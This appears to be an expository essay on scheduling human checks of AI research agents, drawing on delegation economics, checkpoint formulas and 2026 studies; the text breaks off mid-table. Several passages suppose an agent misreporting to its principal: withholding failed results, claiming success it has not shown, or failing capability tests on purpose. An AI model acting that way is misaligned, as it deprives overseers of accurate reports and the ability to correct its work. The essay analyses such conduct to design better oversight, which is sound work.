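# When to Check In on AI Agents That Do Research: Timing Reports Under Partly Shared Interests

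## The problem: research that the principal cannot watch

When a person or an organisation hands research to an AI agent, somebody has to decide when to check on the work. An AI agent is a system, usually built on a language model, that carries out a task over many steps (writing code, running experiments, reading the results) with little help along the way. Deciding when to check is a problem in an older subject, the economics of delegation, which studies how one party can get good work and honest information from another whose work she cannot fully observe. Economists call the party who commissions the work and decides what to do with it the principal, and the party who does it the agent.

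Suppose a research lead wants to know whether her team should replace its training method with a new one. On Monday she gives the question to an agent, with a computing budget and a limit of ten days. The agent writes the code and runs small trials, then drops some and repeats others at a larger scale. She can ask for a report on any day. If she asks on Tuesday, the agent will have hardly begun and its answer will be of little use. If she waits until the middle of the following week, the agent may have spent days on a variant of the method that she has no use for, or it may have had the answer since Thursday. Whichever day she picks, the agent is her only source on what happened in the trials, and it may favour adoption more than she does.

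### What a check-in is for

A check-in is any moment when the principal takes a report or looks at the work, and may then redirect it, stop it or act on it. It can help her in three separate ways. She can correct the agent's course, for example if it has been testing on the wrong data. She can decide sooner, if the evidence is already good enough and more days of work would add nothing. And the agent may work and report differently because it expects a check, even if she then finds nothing to correct or decide.

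The best date depends on which of these she wants. A correction is worth most soon after the mistake, before further work rests on it. A decision can move forward only once the evidence is strong enough to tip it, and she does not know in advance when that will be. The effect on behaviour depends on when the agent expects the check. *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020) studies a regulator who pays to inspect a firm whose quality changes over time. If the regulator mainly wants information, reviews on fixed dates are best. If she mainly wants to keep the firm trying, random inspections that are equally likely at every moment work best, because a firm that has just passed a scheduled review has little reason to exert itself until the next one is near. If both matter, the best policy can combine the two. Each inspection is followed by a fixed period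 without inspections, then possibly an inspection at the end of that period, and after that by inspections at random.

A check can be worthwhile solely because of its effect on the agent's behaviour. *Midterm Review* (Cetemen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) models a project with a single review partway through, where this effect is the only possible benefit. Output before the review is evidence of how hard the agent worked but not of how difficult or promising the rest of the project is, so the principal cannot use it to correct course or reassess the project's prospects. She still gains from the review if the cap on what she can pay is tight enough, because she can reward a good first phase with easier terms in the second and punish a bad one by ending the project. A later review gives her a better measure of effort but leaves less future work to use as a reward, while a review very close to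 the start is strictly harmful. Cetemen and colleagues contrast this with an earlier model by Ray (2007), in which the interim evaluation lets the principal identify projects with poor prospects and decide sooner to end them.

An AI agent has no salary or career to protect, so easier terms may not matter to it. The example still helps separate the purposes of checking. A principal who checks to stay informed is solving a different problem from one who checks to keep the agent honest, so there is no reason for them to use the same schedule.

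### Asking and inspecting

The principal can check in by asking the agent and relying on its unverified answer, or by inspecting the work itself, which takes time and resources. The research lead asks when she writes "does the method help?" and reads the reply. She inspects when she opens the code, reruns a trial and checks that no test data got into the training data.

Economic models tend to assume either that the principal cannot inspect the work or that an inspection reveals its quality with certainty. In *Delegating learning* (Escobar and Zhang, 2021), the principal learns only from the agent's messages, which cost nothing to send. In the model of Varas and colleagues, a regulator pays a fixed sum for each inspection and learns the firm's current quality for certain. Inspecting real research falls somewhere between, since a reviewer who spends an afternoon on several thousand lines of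 unfamiliar code can easily miss the flaw that matters.

Many disagreements about how often to check on an agent come down to whether people mean asking it for a report or inspecting its work. Asking takes so little effort that the principal could do it every hour, but if the agent would give the same answer whatever it had found, the answer carries no information and asking more often does not help. Inspection does not depend on the agent's candour in this way, but it uses up the principal's time, which is presumably what she hoped to save by delegating.

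The principal cannot simply watch everything the agent does. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026), in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*, list the obstacles for agents built on language models. Their main case is one AI system supervising others, though they apply the argument to human supervisors too. An agent works within a context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take into account at once, and its supervisor does not automatically see what has passed through that window. The principal can read the model's parameters, but it is hard to work out from those numbers what the model is computing. When an agent explains a decision, it typically composes the explanation afterwards, and the intermediate reasoning may reach the principal only in part or not at all.

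A principal can store every line that the agent reads and writes in its context window, but reviewing that record takes a lot of work. If she gives the job to a second AI system, she has to rely on that system's account of the first.

### Interests that overlap only in part

If the agent wanted exactly what the principal wants, it would tell her what it believed when she asked, and she would inspect its work only to catch honest mistakes. The problem is harder when their interests are only partly shared, meaning that they agree on which outcomes are good or bad but weigh gains, losses or delay differently.

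In Escobar and Zhang's model, the principal and agent both gain if she invests in a good project and both lose if she invests in a bad one, but they differ in how large the gain is compared with the loss. They can therefore disagree about investing even when they agree on the chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that both think the new training method has a 40% chance of working. The agent values a success at 2 and a failure at −1, so adopting the method now is worth 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1 = 0.2 to it, and it prefers adopting the method to dropping it. The principal values a success at 1 and a failure at −1, so adopting is worth 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to her, and she prefers to drop it.

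Discounting accounts for delay by making a payoff worth less the later it arrives. The usual formula multiplies a payoff that arrives at time *t* by e^(−rt), where *r* is the discount rate. At a rate of 5% a day, a success that arrives four days late keeps about 82% of its value. Waiting for more evidence therefore reduces the value of a later payoff, and the reduction is larger for a party with a higher discount rate.

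Saying that an AI agent "wants" something need not imply that it has an inner life. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) allows the word to be read literally or as shorthand for choices coherent enough to look like the pursuit of a goal.

### Learning in private

In most textbook cases of private information, one side knows something before the deal begins, as the seller of a used car knows the condition of its gearbox. Rauba and colleagues use this example for what economists call adverse selection, where the hidden information is an existing fact about the agent or its goods. They contrast it with moral hazard, where the agent's actions after the deal are hidden, such as how hard an employee works when unobserved.

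An agent doing delegated research also learns privately. In Escobar and Zhang's model, the principal and agent start with the same estimate of whether the project is good. Evidence then arrives at an unpredictable time, and only the agent knows whether it has arrived and what it shows. Escobar and Zhang distinguish this from two related models. In Grenadier and colleagues (2016), the agent is informed from the outset. In Guo (2016), the agent starts with private information, but everybody can see the results of its experiments once they begin. On Monday, the research lead would have learned nothing by questioning her agent, because it knew nothing she did not. By Thursday, she cannot tell whether it has a great deal to hide or nothing at all.

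The absence of a result is itself evidence, and Bayesian updating gives the way to weigh it. The rule is to revise a belief according to how likely the observation would have been if the claim were true and how likely if it were false. Say both parties start at 50%. If the method works, the agent has a 60% chance of establishing this by Thursday; if the method fails, it has only a 20% chance of establishing that. Then an agent with no result on Thursday should believe in the method with probability

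(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 1/3.

No news is bad news here, because a working method would probably have shown itself by now. Swap the two chances and the same lack of a result lifts the belief to two thirds; make them equal and it stays at one half. Escobar and Zhang write this in continuous time. With *p* for the belief that the project is good, λ₁ for the rate at which conclusive good news arrives if it is, and λ₀ for the rate of conclusive bad news if it is not, the belief of an agent that has seen nothing changes at the rate

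dp/dt = −(λ₁ − λ₀) p(1 − p).

While no news arrives, a party's belief drifts down if good news would come faster than bad. It drifts fastest near one half, where the party is least sure.

The principal can make this calculation, as the agent does, only if she knows that the agent has found nothing, and the agent's silence does not establish that. A silent agent may have found nothing, or it may have seen the method fail and be withholding the result while it tries a variant. It may also have confirmed that the method works and be keeping quiet so that the project continues, or it may never have run the trials.

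A positive report has the same weakness, because it reads the same whether or not the agent is honest. If an honest agent says on Thursday that the method works, her belief that it does should rise to 100%, since results in this example are conclusive. If the agent instead claims success unless it has proved the method a failure, it will make that claim every time the method works and 80% of the time when it doesn't. Her belief should then rise only from 50% to about 56%.

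Conclusive results are a simplification, and so is Escobar and Zhang's assumption that the agent uses no resources to learn. A real trial usually shifts the odds a little and uses computing time. Inconclusive results make a report easier to slant, because the agent can overstate weak evidence without inventing any.

### Statements, evidence and promises

Economists call a message cheap talk if it is free to send and nobody can verify it. Such a message can be true, and it can be quite informative if the two sides' interests are close enough. But the agent's only incentive to be honest is that it does at least as well by telling the truth as by misreporting.

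Hard evidence is material that the agent can withhold but cannot fabricate. Bergemann and colleagues apply the idea to AI capabilities, where a system that can pass a difficult test can fail it on purpose, but one that lacks the ability cannot pass. In the running case, a trained model that the principal can run on her own test data comes close to being hard evidence. The agent could keep the model from her, but it could not hand over a model that performs well unless it had one. Such evidence can support a claim to have found something but not a claim to have found nothing, because an agent that is hiding a result and an agent that has none will both hand over nothing.

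An agent that considers the consequences of its report also has to predict how the principal will respond, and she may be able to bind herself in advance to a response for each possible report. This ability is called commitment. In *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), for example, a principal consults an expert and can also use a public study. She starts by announcing a rule that fixes her action for every combination of expert report and study outcome. Without such a rule, she would hear the advice and then do whatever looked best to her, and the expert would choose its words with that in mind.

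The principal commits to different things in different models. In Varas and colleagues' model, a regulator commits to a policy for when to inspect. In Escobar and Zhang's model, the principal commits to when she will invest, given every sequence of messages she might receive. The agent's messages there are still cheap talk, so her commitment changes what the agent can get by making a statement but doesn't make the statement any easier to verify.

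### Research agents in 2026

At least one large laboratory now routinely gives agents research tasks long enough to raise these questions. OpenAI announced in its post *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled human several days. People still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours to the day. At that ratio, the researchers could not follow all of the agents' work as it happened, even if they did nothing else.

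Researchers do step in often. According to OpenAI, over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person an estimated four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reported the same figure as the share of tasks that "required" an intervention. That is a stronger claim, because the agent might have succeeded without the researcher's help.

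OpenAI calls its measurement efforts preliminary. An AI classifier judged which tasks had succeeded, and the count of interventions leaves out sessions with an uncertain outcome. The count also covers only successes, so it cannot show how many failed tasks an earlier intervention would have saved. It is reasonable evidence that people check in on these agents a good deal, at least on the harder tasks, but it cannot show whether they do so at the right moments.

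## Spacing checks on an agent that makes honest mistakes

The best times to check are easiest to work out for an agent that fully shares the principal's goals but makes mistakes without noticing. If it mislabels a column of data on the first morning, everything it builds on that column is worthless until somebody finds the error. Spoiled work piles up if the principal waits too long between checks, but each check takes up her time. She checks only to stay informed, and Varas and colleagues found that fixed review dates work best in that case, so she only has to decide how far apart to set them.

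### The square-root rule

Suppose the agent makes errors at random moments, at an average rate of *h* per hour, and each check takes *c* hours. The principal checks every Δ hours. Each check reveals any error and where it occurred, and the agent then redoes the work from that point.

Checking costs *c*/Δ per hour of work. For the cost of errors, take a single interval between two checks. If the interval is short compared with the usual time between errors, it contains an error with a probability of about *h*Δ. The error is as likely to fall at one moment as at another, so on average half of the interval's work comes after it and is wasted. That is an expected loss of *h*Δ × Δ/2 per interval, or *h*Δ/2 per hour. The total loss per hour is

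L(Δ) = c/Δ + hΔ/2.

Lengthening the interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The slope, −c/Δ² + h/2, is zero at

Δ = √(2c/h),

where the two terms are equal and the loss is √(2ch).

Suppose the agent makes one error every ten hours (*h* = 0.1) and a check takes twelve minutes (*c* = 0.2). The best interval between checks is √(0.4/0.1) = 2 hours. Checks then take up 0.2/2 = 0.1 of working time and errors waste another 0.1 × 2/2 = 0.1, for a total overhead of 20%. Because of the square root, an agent that makes a quarter as many errors needs checks half as often.

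The formula approximates the chance of an error as *h*Δ, which is reasonable only while *h*Δ is well below one. Here it is 0.2. A second error in an already spoiled interval does little further harm, so the formula slightly overstates the damage. The exact spoiled share of each interval is 1 − (1 − e^(−*h*Δ))/(*h*Δ), or 9.4% instead of 10%. Using the exact share lengthens the best interval from 2 hours to about 2.15. Both versions ignore errors that the agent makes while redoing the work.

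Computer engineers have used the rule since 1974 to decide how often a long computation should save its state. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues, 2024) gives a short derivation of the original result, √(2 × average time to failure × time to save). A crash is obvious at once and destroys the work done since the last save. The principal instead faces errors that go unnoticed and spoil the work done from then until the next check. In both cases, the average loss is half an interval of work.

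The factor of 2 applies only if the check shows where the error came in. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) applies the rule to agents built on language models, with a verifier that only accepts or rejects the work done since the last checkpoint. A rejection discards all of that work, so each error loses a full interval, and the best spacing is, to a first approximation, √(c/h). With the figures above, that means a check every 1.4 hours and an overhead of 28%. Locating the error therefore saves about 8% of working time, minus the time spent locating it.

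Nobody knows *h* precisely for a new research task. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) describes the rule as only a rough estimate even for computers, because it assumes that the error rate is constant and that every checkpoint takes the same amount of time. A particular machine's error rate can also be hard to find out. But the loss changes little near its minimum. In the illustration, checking every hour or every four hours raises the overhead only from 20% to 25%, and the principal would have to misjudge the error rate by a factor of four to choose either interval.

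Refinements of the formula matter even less. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) compares two ways of allowing for recovery time after a failure. If recovery took an hour here, one formula would give an interval of 1.9 hours and the other 2.3, but the difference in overhead is negligible by the simple loss formula.

### Checkpoints in a task with known steps

Agents usually work in separate steps, and some steps are riskier than others or take longer to check. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the choice of checkpoints as a minimum-time scheduling problem, choosing the steps after which the user should check the work to minimize the expected time to a correct result. They first posted the paper in October 2025 and revised it in February 2026 for CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction.

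They began by watching eight people supervise existing agents. Each person spent 45 minutes on five tasks: planning a trip, filling a shopping cart, turning invoices into a spreadsheet, editing an image and cooking in the video game *Overcooked*. The participants checked every step of the first task and only the end result of the other four. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. They didn't want to check everything either, and one said it would be better to do the job without the agent than to check that much.

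In all 40 trials, participants compared the result with what they had asked for. In 35, they then went back through the agent's history, usually from the beginning, to find the first wrong step. In 33, they told the agent how to correct it, and the agent normally redid the task from that step onward. Zhou and colleagues call these stages confirmation, diagnosis, correction and redo, and their model includes a time for each.

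The model assumes that a result is clearly right or wrong and that an error ruins every later step. Once the user has verified a step, she treats everything before it as correct, so she only has to search forward from there. Write *V*(*i*) for the least expected time to finish when step *i* is the last verified one. If the next check comes after step *j*, the expected time is

T(i, j) = confirm + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [diagnose + correct + redo + V(m − 1)],

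where the sum runs over the steps *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. Diagnosis covers the steps from *i* + 1 to *m*, and redoing covers those from *m* to *j*. A distant checkpoint saves confirmations but lengthens both. An algorithm starts from the last step, where a check always takes place, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from every position.

With equal steps, this is close to the square-root rule. In one of their simulations of image editing, each step succeeds 91% of the time, a confirmation takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step during diagnosis takes 3 seconds, and redoing a step takes 10. An error therefore adds about 13 seconds for each step that the user must inspect or the agent must redo, and the rule gives √(2 × 10/(0.09 × 13)), or about four steps between checks. A direct calculation for a long task, using the same times, also gives four. The best spacing depends heavily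 on reliability. In a 16-step task, Zhou and colleagues' algorithm placed a check after almost every step when steps succeeded 70% of the time or less, and only one check, at the end, when they succeeded 99% of the time. For comparison, *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before an intervention.

For the main evaluation, Zhou and colleagues recruited 48 people from a university community to work with a simulated agent. The tasks were shopping (8 steps, with an assumed accuracy of 87.5% per step), image editing (12 steps, 91%) and *Overcooked* (16 steps, 93%). Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with checks where the model placed them and once with a check only at the end. The agent's speed and mistakes were the same under both schedules. A seventh trial contained no error, so that participants would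 not expect one every time.

The intermediate checks cut the average completion time from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, or 13.5%. The saving was 17.4% for shopping, 7.5% for image editing and 15.6% for *Overcooked*. Participants spent more time confirming in total but 17% less on diagnosis, and the agent spent 22% less time redoing work. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks and 7 preferred a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut completion time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased completion time by 4.5% when the error came late.

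These savings probably overstate the schedule's benefit. All six paired trials contained an error, but at the assumed accuracies about a third of runs would contain none, and in those runs the extra checks would take time without catching anything. The reported times also seem to include work by the agent that participants did not sit through, because seven trials at the average length would take nearly half an hour and the sessions lasted about 15 minutes.

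The experiment also cannot show that the exact positions of the checks matter, since it compared the schedule only with a single check at the end. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a simulation by comparing their schedule with random policies that made each step a checkpoint with a fixed probability. Their schedule did only slightly better than the best random policy in all three domains. So with equal steps, most of the benefit comes from making about the right number of checks, as the flat loss curve of the square-root rule also suggests.

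*The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) reports a much larger effect from checking along the way, in a chain of language-model agents that pass their work to one another. Without any checks, 60.7% of false statements remained in the final report. A check at the end left 58.4%, and the same automatic check after every handoff left 16.2%. The paper attributes the difference to timing alone, but the check at the end could only detect errors, while the checks at handoffs could pass corrections on to the next agent. A final check followed by a repair would presumably have done better than the final check alone, but it would have required redoing work.

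### Why gaps might widen

Nothing so far gives a reason to check more often at the start of a project than at the end. An early error does the most damage if the principal checks only at the end, which explains the 29% saving in Zhou and colleagues' experiment. But if she checks regularly, an error made in the first hour and caught in the second does no more damage than one made in the ninth and caught in the tenth.

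Luo and Ding (2026), in *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, argue that checks should nevertheless be more frequent at the start than later. In their model, an agent builds something in *T* stages, such as the sections of a paper, and a person can review the draft after *K* of them. The agent does not know exactly what she wants. At each review, she corrects the draft so far and the agent learns more about her intentions. The problem is to choose which *K* stages to review so as to minimise the expected squared distance between the finished work and what she wanted, plus a penalty for the reviews.

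The results depend mainly on two assumptions. The first is that misalignment accumulates, so a stage produced long after the last review is further from what the person wants than one produced just after it. The second is that later reviews take more effort because the draft is longer. Luo and Ding also assume that the expected error depends only on the number of stages since the last review, regardless of where in the project they fall, and that each review reduces the error to a fixed fraction κ of its previous size.

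Error accumulation is enough by itself to make equal spacing best. In the paper's simplest case, the error grows by the same amount σ² with each stage since the last review. A gap of two stages then contains 1 + 2 = 3 units of σ², a gap of three contains 6, and a gap of four contains 10. Two gaps of three therefore contain 12 units in total, while a gap of four and a gap of two contain 13. Lengthening one of two equal gaps adds more error than shortening the other removes, so when reviews are free, the best gaps differ by at most one stage.

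When two schedules have the same gaps in a different order, the rising cost of reviews determines which is better. A schedule with reviews after stages 4 and 6 has a gap of four followed by a gap of two. Swapping the gaps moves the first review to after stage 2 and leaves the second where it was. The total error is still 13 units, but the first review costs less because it covers two stages of work instead of four. The same swap improves any schedule in which a longer gap comes directly before a shorter one, so in the best schedule the gaps between reviews never shrink. Luo and Ding call this the nonuniformity principle. It does not constrain the stretch after the last review.

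Gaps that never shrink can still all be equal. Whether they should widen depends on how steeply the effort of a review rises. Moving from gaps of three and three to two and four adds one unit of error, worth κσ² after review, and spares the reviewer one stage of reading. If each stage takes effort λ to read, the move is worthwhile only when λ is greater than κσ².

Luo and Ding's scheduling algorithm starts with gaps of one stage, then adds the remaining stages one at a time, each to the gap where it increases the total loss least. For ten stages, three reviews and κ = 0.2, the gaps are three, three and four stages, in some order, if there is no penalty for reviewing. With a penalty of 0.4σ² for each stage read, the reviews move to stages 1, 4 and 9. If the penalty is large enough, all three reviews come in the first three stages and nobody reviews the last seven.

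They tested six schedules on two tasks, each with ten stages and three reviews. In the first, a language model wrote the related-work section for each of 40 conference papers from the title and abstract. In the second, it built ten web pages from a short brief. Language models also served as the reviewer, which could see the real section or the full design brief, and as the judge, which scored the results from 1 to 10. They measured reviewing effort by the amount of draft read, in tokens (the pieces language models divide text into) for the first task and in stages for the second.

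| Reviews after stages | Related work: quality | Tokens read | Web pages: quality | Stages read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.93 | 0 | 4.36 | 0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4.86 | 511 | 6.21 | 6 |
| 1, 3, 6 | 4.94 | 819 | 7.74 | 10 |
| 1, 4, 9 | 5.06 | 1,122 | 7.04 | 14 |
| 2, 5, 8 | 5.01 | 1,180 | 7.56 | 15 |
| 7, 8, 9 | 5.05 | 1,797 | 6.58 | 24 |

These results are weaker evidence for widening gaps than Luo and Ding suggest. They treat the results as confirmation because widening gaps scored highest in both tasks at moderate cost. For related work, the five schedules with reviews lie within 0.2 points of one another, with standard errors of 0.12 to 0.18, so the scores show that reviews help but give little evidence about when to hold them. For web pages, the best widening schedule beat the nearly equal one by 0.18 points, about one standard error, and the other widening schedule did worse than both.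 The nearly equal schedule has gaps of two, three and three, so it also satisfies the principle. Only the schedule with all its reviews at the end violates it, and that schedule does look poor, since it cost the most in both tasks and scored badly on the web pages.

### What would narrow the gaps again

The case for widening gaps depends on the reviewer rereading the whole draft each time. If she reads only what is new, she reads the same total amount by the last review however she spaces the earlier ones. Changing their timing then saves no reading, and equal spacing is best again. Zhou and colleagues' participants were closer to this second case. With intermediate checks, the average confirmation took 38% less time because they only had to consider the latest steps. Research probably falls in between, since a reviewer doesn't need to reread all the code every time but may have to revisit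 an early choice about the data to judge a later result.

Errors may also become more likely as the work goes on. An agent that runs its trials correctly can still make mistakes when it combines the results and decides which comparisons are fair. The swap argument then fails because it moves the longer gap to a period when errors are more frequent. If the error rate *h(t)* and the cost of a check *c(t)* both change slowly, the square-root rule still holds roughly, and the best interval at time *t* is √(2c(t)/h(t)). The gaps between checks widen when the cost of a check grows faster than the error rate and narrow when it grows more slowly. In the earlier illustration, if the cost of a check doubles over the project while the error rate quadruples, the best interval shrinks from 2 hours to about 1.4 hours.

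Simulations by Zhou and colleagues show both effects. When they made the confirmation time rise steadily from 5 to 12.5 seconds over 16 steps, the best checkpoints moved further apart towards the end. When they kept it constant but set the success rate to 90% for the first five steps, 75% for steps 6 to 9 and 95% for the rest, the best checkpoints clustered around steps 6 to 9.

A principal who mainly wants to trace a failure to its source also has reason to space her checks evenly. *The Critical Horizon* (2026) studies a process in which evidence about which step caused a failure fades with each later step, so the longest gap between checks determines the worst-case error in attributing the failure. In a 20-step process, that error was 0.41 with checks after steps 5, 10 and 15, and 0.77 with all three checks near the start or near the end.

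Uncertainty about the agent, by contrast, favors checking more often early on. One of Zhou and colleagues' participants compared the agent to a new employee, whose manager wants to see intermediate work until it has been right several times. Zhou and colleagues' model can accommodate this if the user starts with a cautious estimate of the success rate and raises it after each correct step. She then checks less often because she has learned that *h* is lower than she feared, and she would check more often again after a failure. The experiment used fixed success rates, so it did not test this.

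*Cadence* (2026) gives some support to a schedule that responds to the agent's progress. It had a language model inspect a coding agent every 3, 5, 9 or 15 steps and add advice. On 155 tasks that the agent had failed without help, the agent solved 23.9% with advice every 3 steps and 14.2% with advice every 15. On the 145 tasks that it had solved alone, longer intervals gave better results. Interrupting an agent that is doing well can therefore do harm beyond the time the check takes, and the square-root rule leaves out that harm unless the principal adds it to *c*.

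### What a check reveals

All of these models for placing a person's checks assume that a check reveals the truth. Under the square-root rule, a check finds every error. In Zhou and colleagues' model, the user always recognises a wrong state and always finds the first wrong step. Luo and Ding allow a review to leave some error behind, but their reviewer knows what she wants, and her feedback always brings the work closer to it.

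People who supervise agents do not reliably find the agents' mistakes. In five of the 40 trials in Zhou and colleagues' first study, participants failed to identify an error. In the three of those that involved *Overcooked*, they saw that something had gone wrong but missed where it began, partly because they expected the agent to correct itself. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident while missing defects that produced no visible failure. They had run generic checks and had not looked for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

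AI reviewers have a similar weakness when their effort is limited. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) planted defects in AI-written drafts and had a language model review them. A reviewer that looked up a single line caught about a third of the defects, twice the rate of a random lookup.

Suppose, for illustration, that each check catches an existing error with probability *q*, independently of earlier checks. On average, an error then lasts half an interval until the first check and another 1/*q* − 1 intervals until a check catches it, so the loss per hour becomes c/Δ + hΔ(1/q − 1/2). With the earlier figures and *q* = 1/3, the best interval falls from 2 hours to about 54 minutes, and the overhead rises from 20% to about 45%. So if checks are unreliable but independent, the principal should check more often, and delegation is worth much less to her.

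A reviewer who misses an error once will often miss it again. If she does not understand a statistical method, she will overlook the same misuse of it at every check, and checking every hour would only add to her work. She needs a different kind of check, such as a rerun on fresh data or a second reviewer with other expertise. Some errors also cannot show up until later work depends on them. Saxena and colleagues find that for computers, when errors take very long to detect, the best interval is at least as long as the delay in detection.

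An honest agent at least does nothing to make its errors harder to find.

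## The value of early and late information when goals are shared

Even when an agent never makes mistakes, the principal has to decide when it should report, because it learns gradually. An early report gives her more time to use the answer but contains less information. The spacing rules for errors are based on a tradeoff between the burden of checking and the work that errors would spoil. Without errors, she instead weighs better evidence against delay.

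Suppose for now that the agent fully shares the principal's goals and tells her everything it has found. She can then treat it as a measuring instrument and decide when to take a reading.

### Why free information cannot hurt

The research lead is deciding whether to adopt a new training method, which she thinks is equally likely to work or to fail. A success is worth 2 to her, a failure is worth −1, and dropping the method is worth 0. Adopting it now therefore has an expected value of 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5.

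Now she can run a free, instant test. A method that works always passes, and one that doesn't work passes half the time. The method fails the test with probability 0.25, and she then drops it. It passes with probability 0.75, which raises the chance that it works to two thirds and makes adopting it worth 2 × 2/3 − 1 × 1/3 = 1. With the test, her expected payoff is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75.

She could always ignore the result and adopt the method anyway, which would give her 0.5 again, so the test cannot leave her worse off. The general proof turns this into one inequality. Let f(j, k) be the probability of result *k* times the expected payoff of action *j* after that result. Without the test, she has to choose one action for all results. With it, she can choose the best action for each:

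Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

In the example, adopting contributes 0.75 after a pass and −0.25 after a fail, and dropping contributes 0 after either. The left side is 0.75 + 0 and the right side is 0.75 − 0.25. The two sides are equal if the same action is best after either result, so information that could not change her decision has no value.

The statistician I. J. Good published this proof in 1967. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

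Skyrms states the proof's assumptions in *The Value of Knowledge*. The test must not change the thing it measures. He gives the example of an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello, who has to keep a match dry, checks it by lighting it. The decision-maker must also expect to revise her beliefs correctly and then choose the best action. Another assumption is that her actions do not change the probabilities of the states she is uncertain about. This can fail in a game, where somebody else responds to what she does, and *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) notes that more information can then lower her expected payoff. An honest agent with the same goals does not create this problem, but a biased one may.

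Finally, the information must be free. Otherwise it is worth obtaining only if its expected value exceeds its cost, the rule that *The Value of Information in Retrospect* (2018) gives for choosing between sources of data. The research lead's test is worth up to 0.25 to her. Delay also reduces the value of the test, and the loss grows with what is at stake. If payoffs lose value at a rate of 10% a day and the test takes *t* days, deciding after the test is worth 0.75e^(−0.1*t*), which falls below 0.5 after about four days. If the test takes longer than that, she would do better to adopt the method untested.

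Waiting can do harm even without discounting if the question changes. Shaiderman and Solan (2026), in *Value of Information in Dynamic Decision Making*, study someone who guesses the state of a randomly changing process once per period and learns only whether each guess was right. Only the last guess counts. If the process starts at its long-run odds, a later final guess is never less valuable on average, because the earlier guesses supply information. If it starts anywhere else, each extra period can lower the value. In an extreme case, a target is in one of two places with odds of two to one, and then moves to either place with equal probability. The best guess is right two thirds of the time today but only half the time tomorrow, even though the guesser will know by then whether today's guess was right. A research lead is in a similar position if her team keeps changing the models to which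 the new method would apply.

### One report at the best date

The agent now learns over time, as in Escobar and Zhang's model. The research lead's payoffs are still 2 and −1, and her belief is still 0.5. If the method works, conclusive good news reaches the agent at a rate of λ₁ = 0.4 a day, after 2.5 days on average. If it does not, conclusive bad news arrives at a rate of λ₀ = 0.1 a day, after ten days on average. The discount rate is *r* = 0.1 a day. The lead can adopt the method at any time but can't undo it. These numbers are illustrative, and the values that follow are calculations from the model.

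Suppose first that the agent reports continuously, so that she hears any news at once. If the method works, good news arrives after a random wait, and on average a success keeps λ₁/(λ₁ + *r*) = 0.4/0.5 = 80% of its value. At a belief of *p*, waiting for good news is therefore worth 0.8 × 2*p* = 1.6*p*. Adopting now is worth 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1. Adopting is better only if *p* exceeds 1/1.4, or about 0.71. This is her belief threshold, the probability of success above which she would rather act than learn more. For any gain *V* and a loss of 1, Escobar and Zhang give it as

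q* = (λ₁ + r)/(rV + λ₁ + r).

She starts at 0.5, so she waits. Her belief only falls while no news arrives, so she never adopts the method without good news. Continuous reporting is worth 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.80 to her, compared with 0.50 for deciding now.

Now let her have only one report, on day *t*, after which she must decide. She adopts the method after good news and drops it after bad news. If there is no news, she adopts it if her belief is still above one third, the point at which 3*p* − 1 is zero. Her belief reaches one third on day 2.3. Before then, she adopts unless bad news has arrived, and the report is worth

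e^(−0.1t) × (1 − 0.5e^(−0.1t)).

The 1 is the value of adopting every method that works (0.5 × 2), and the other term in the brackets is the loss from failures that the agent has not yet discovered. After day 2.3, she adopts only on good news, and the value is

e^(−0.1t) × (1 − e^(−0.4t)).

The second expression is highest when e^(0.4*t*) = 5, which gives *t* = 4.0 days and a value of 0.535.

| Day of the only report | Value if the same report came at once | Value with the delay |
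|---|---|---|
| 0 (decide now) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.495 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.484 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.518 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.535 |
| 6 | 0.91 | 0.499 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 0.361 |

The middle column leaves out the delay and never falls, as Good's argument implies. With the delay included, a report on day 1 or day 2 is worse than no report. On those days she would adopt the method after either good news or no news, so only bad news could change her mind, and the chance that it has arrived by the end of day 1 is just under 5%. That is too small to make up for a day's discounting. A single report beats an immediate decision only if it comes between about day 2.6 and day 6, and even on the best date it adds only 0.035.

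### The chance to report again

The single report helps so little because she has to decide as soon as she gets it. If the agent has found nothing by day 4, she believes the method has a 23% chance of working, and she drops it. If another report were coming, she could wait for it before deciding.

Suppose the agent reports every Δ days until there is news. If the method works, the first report brings good news with probability 1 − e^(−0.4Δ). If it doesn't, she is in the same position Δ days later, with the remaining value reduced by the delay and by the chance that good news has already come. Adding up the series gives

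v(Δ) = e^(−0.1Δ) × (1 − e^(−0.4Δ))/(1 − e^(−0.5Δ)).

The values for an honest agent are then as follows.

| Reports | Value to the principal |
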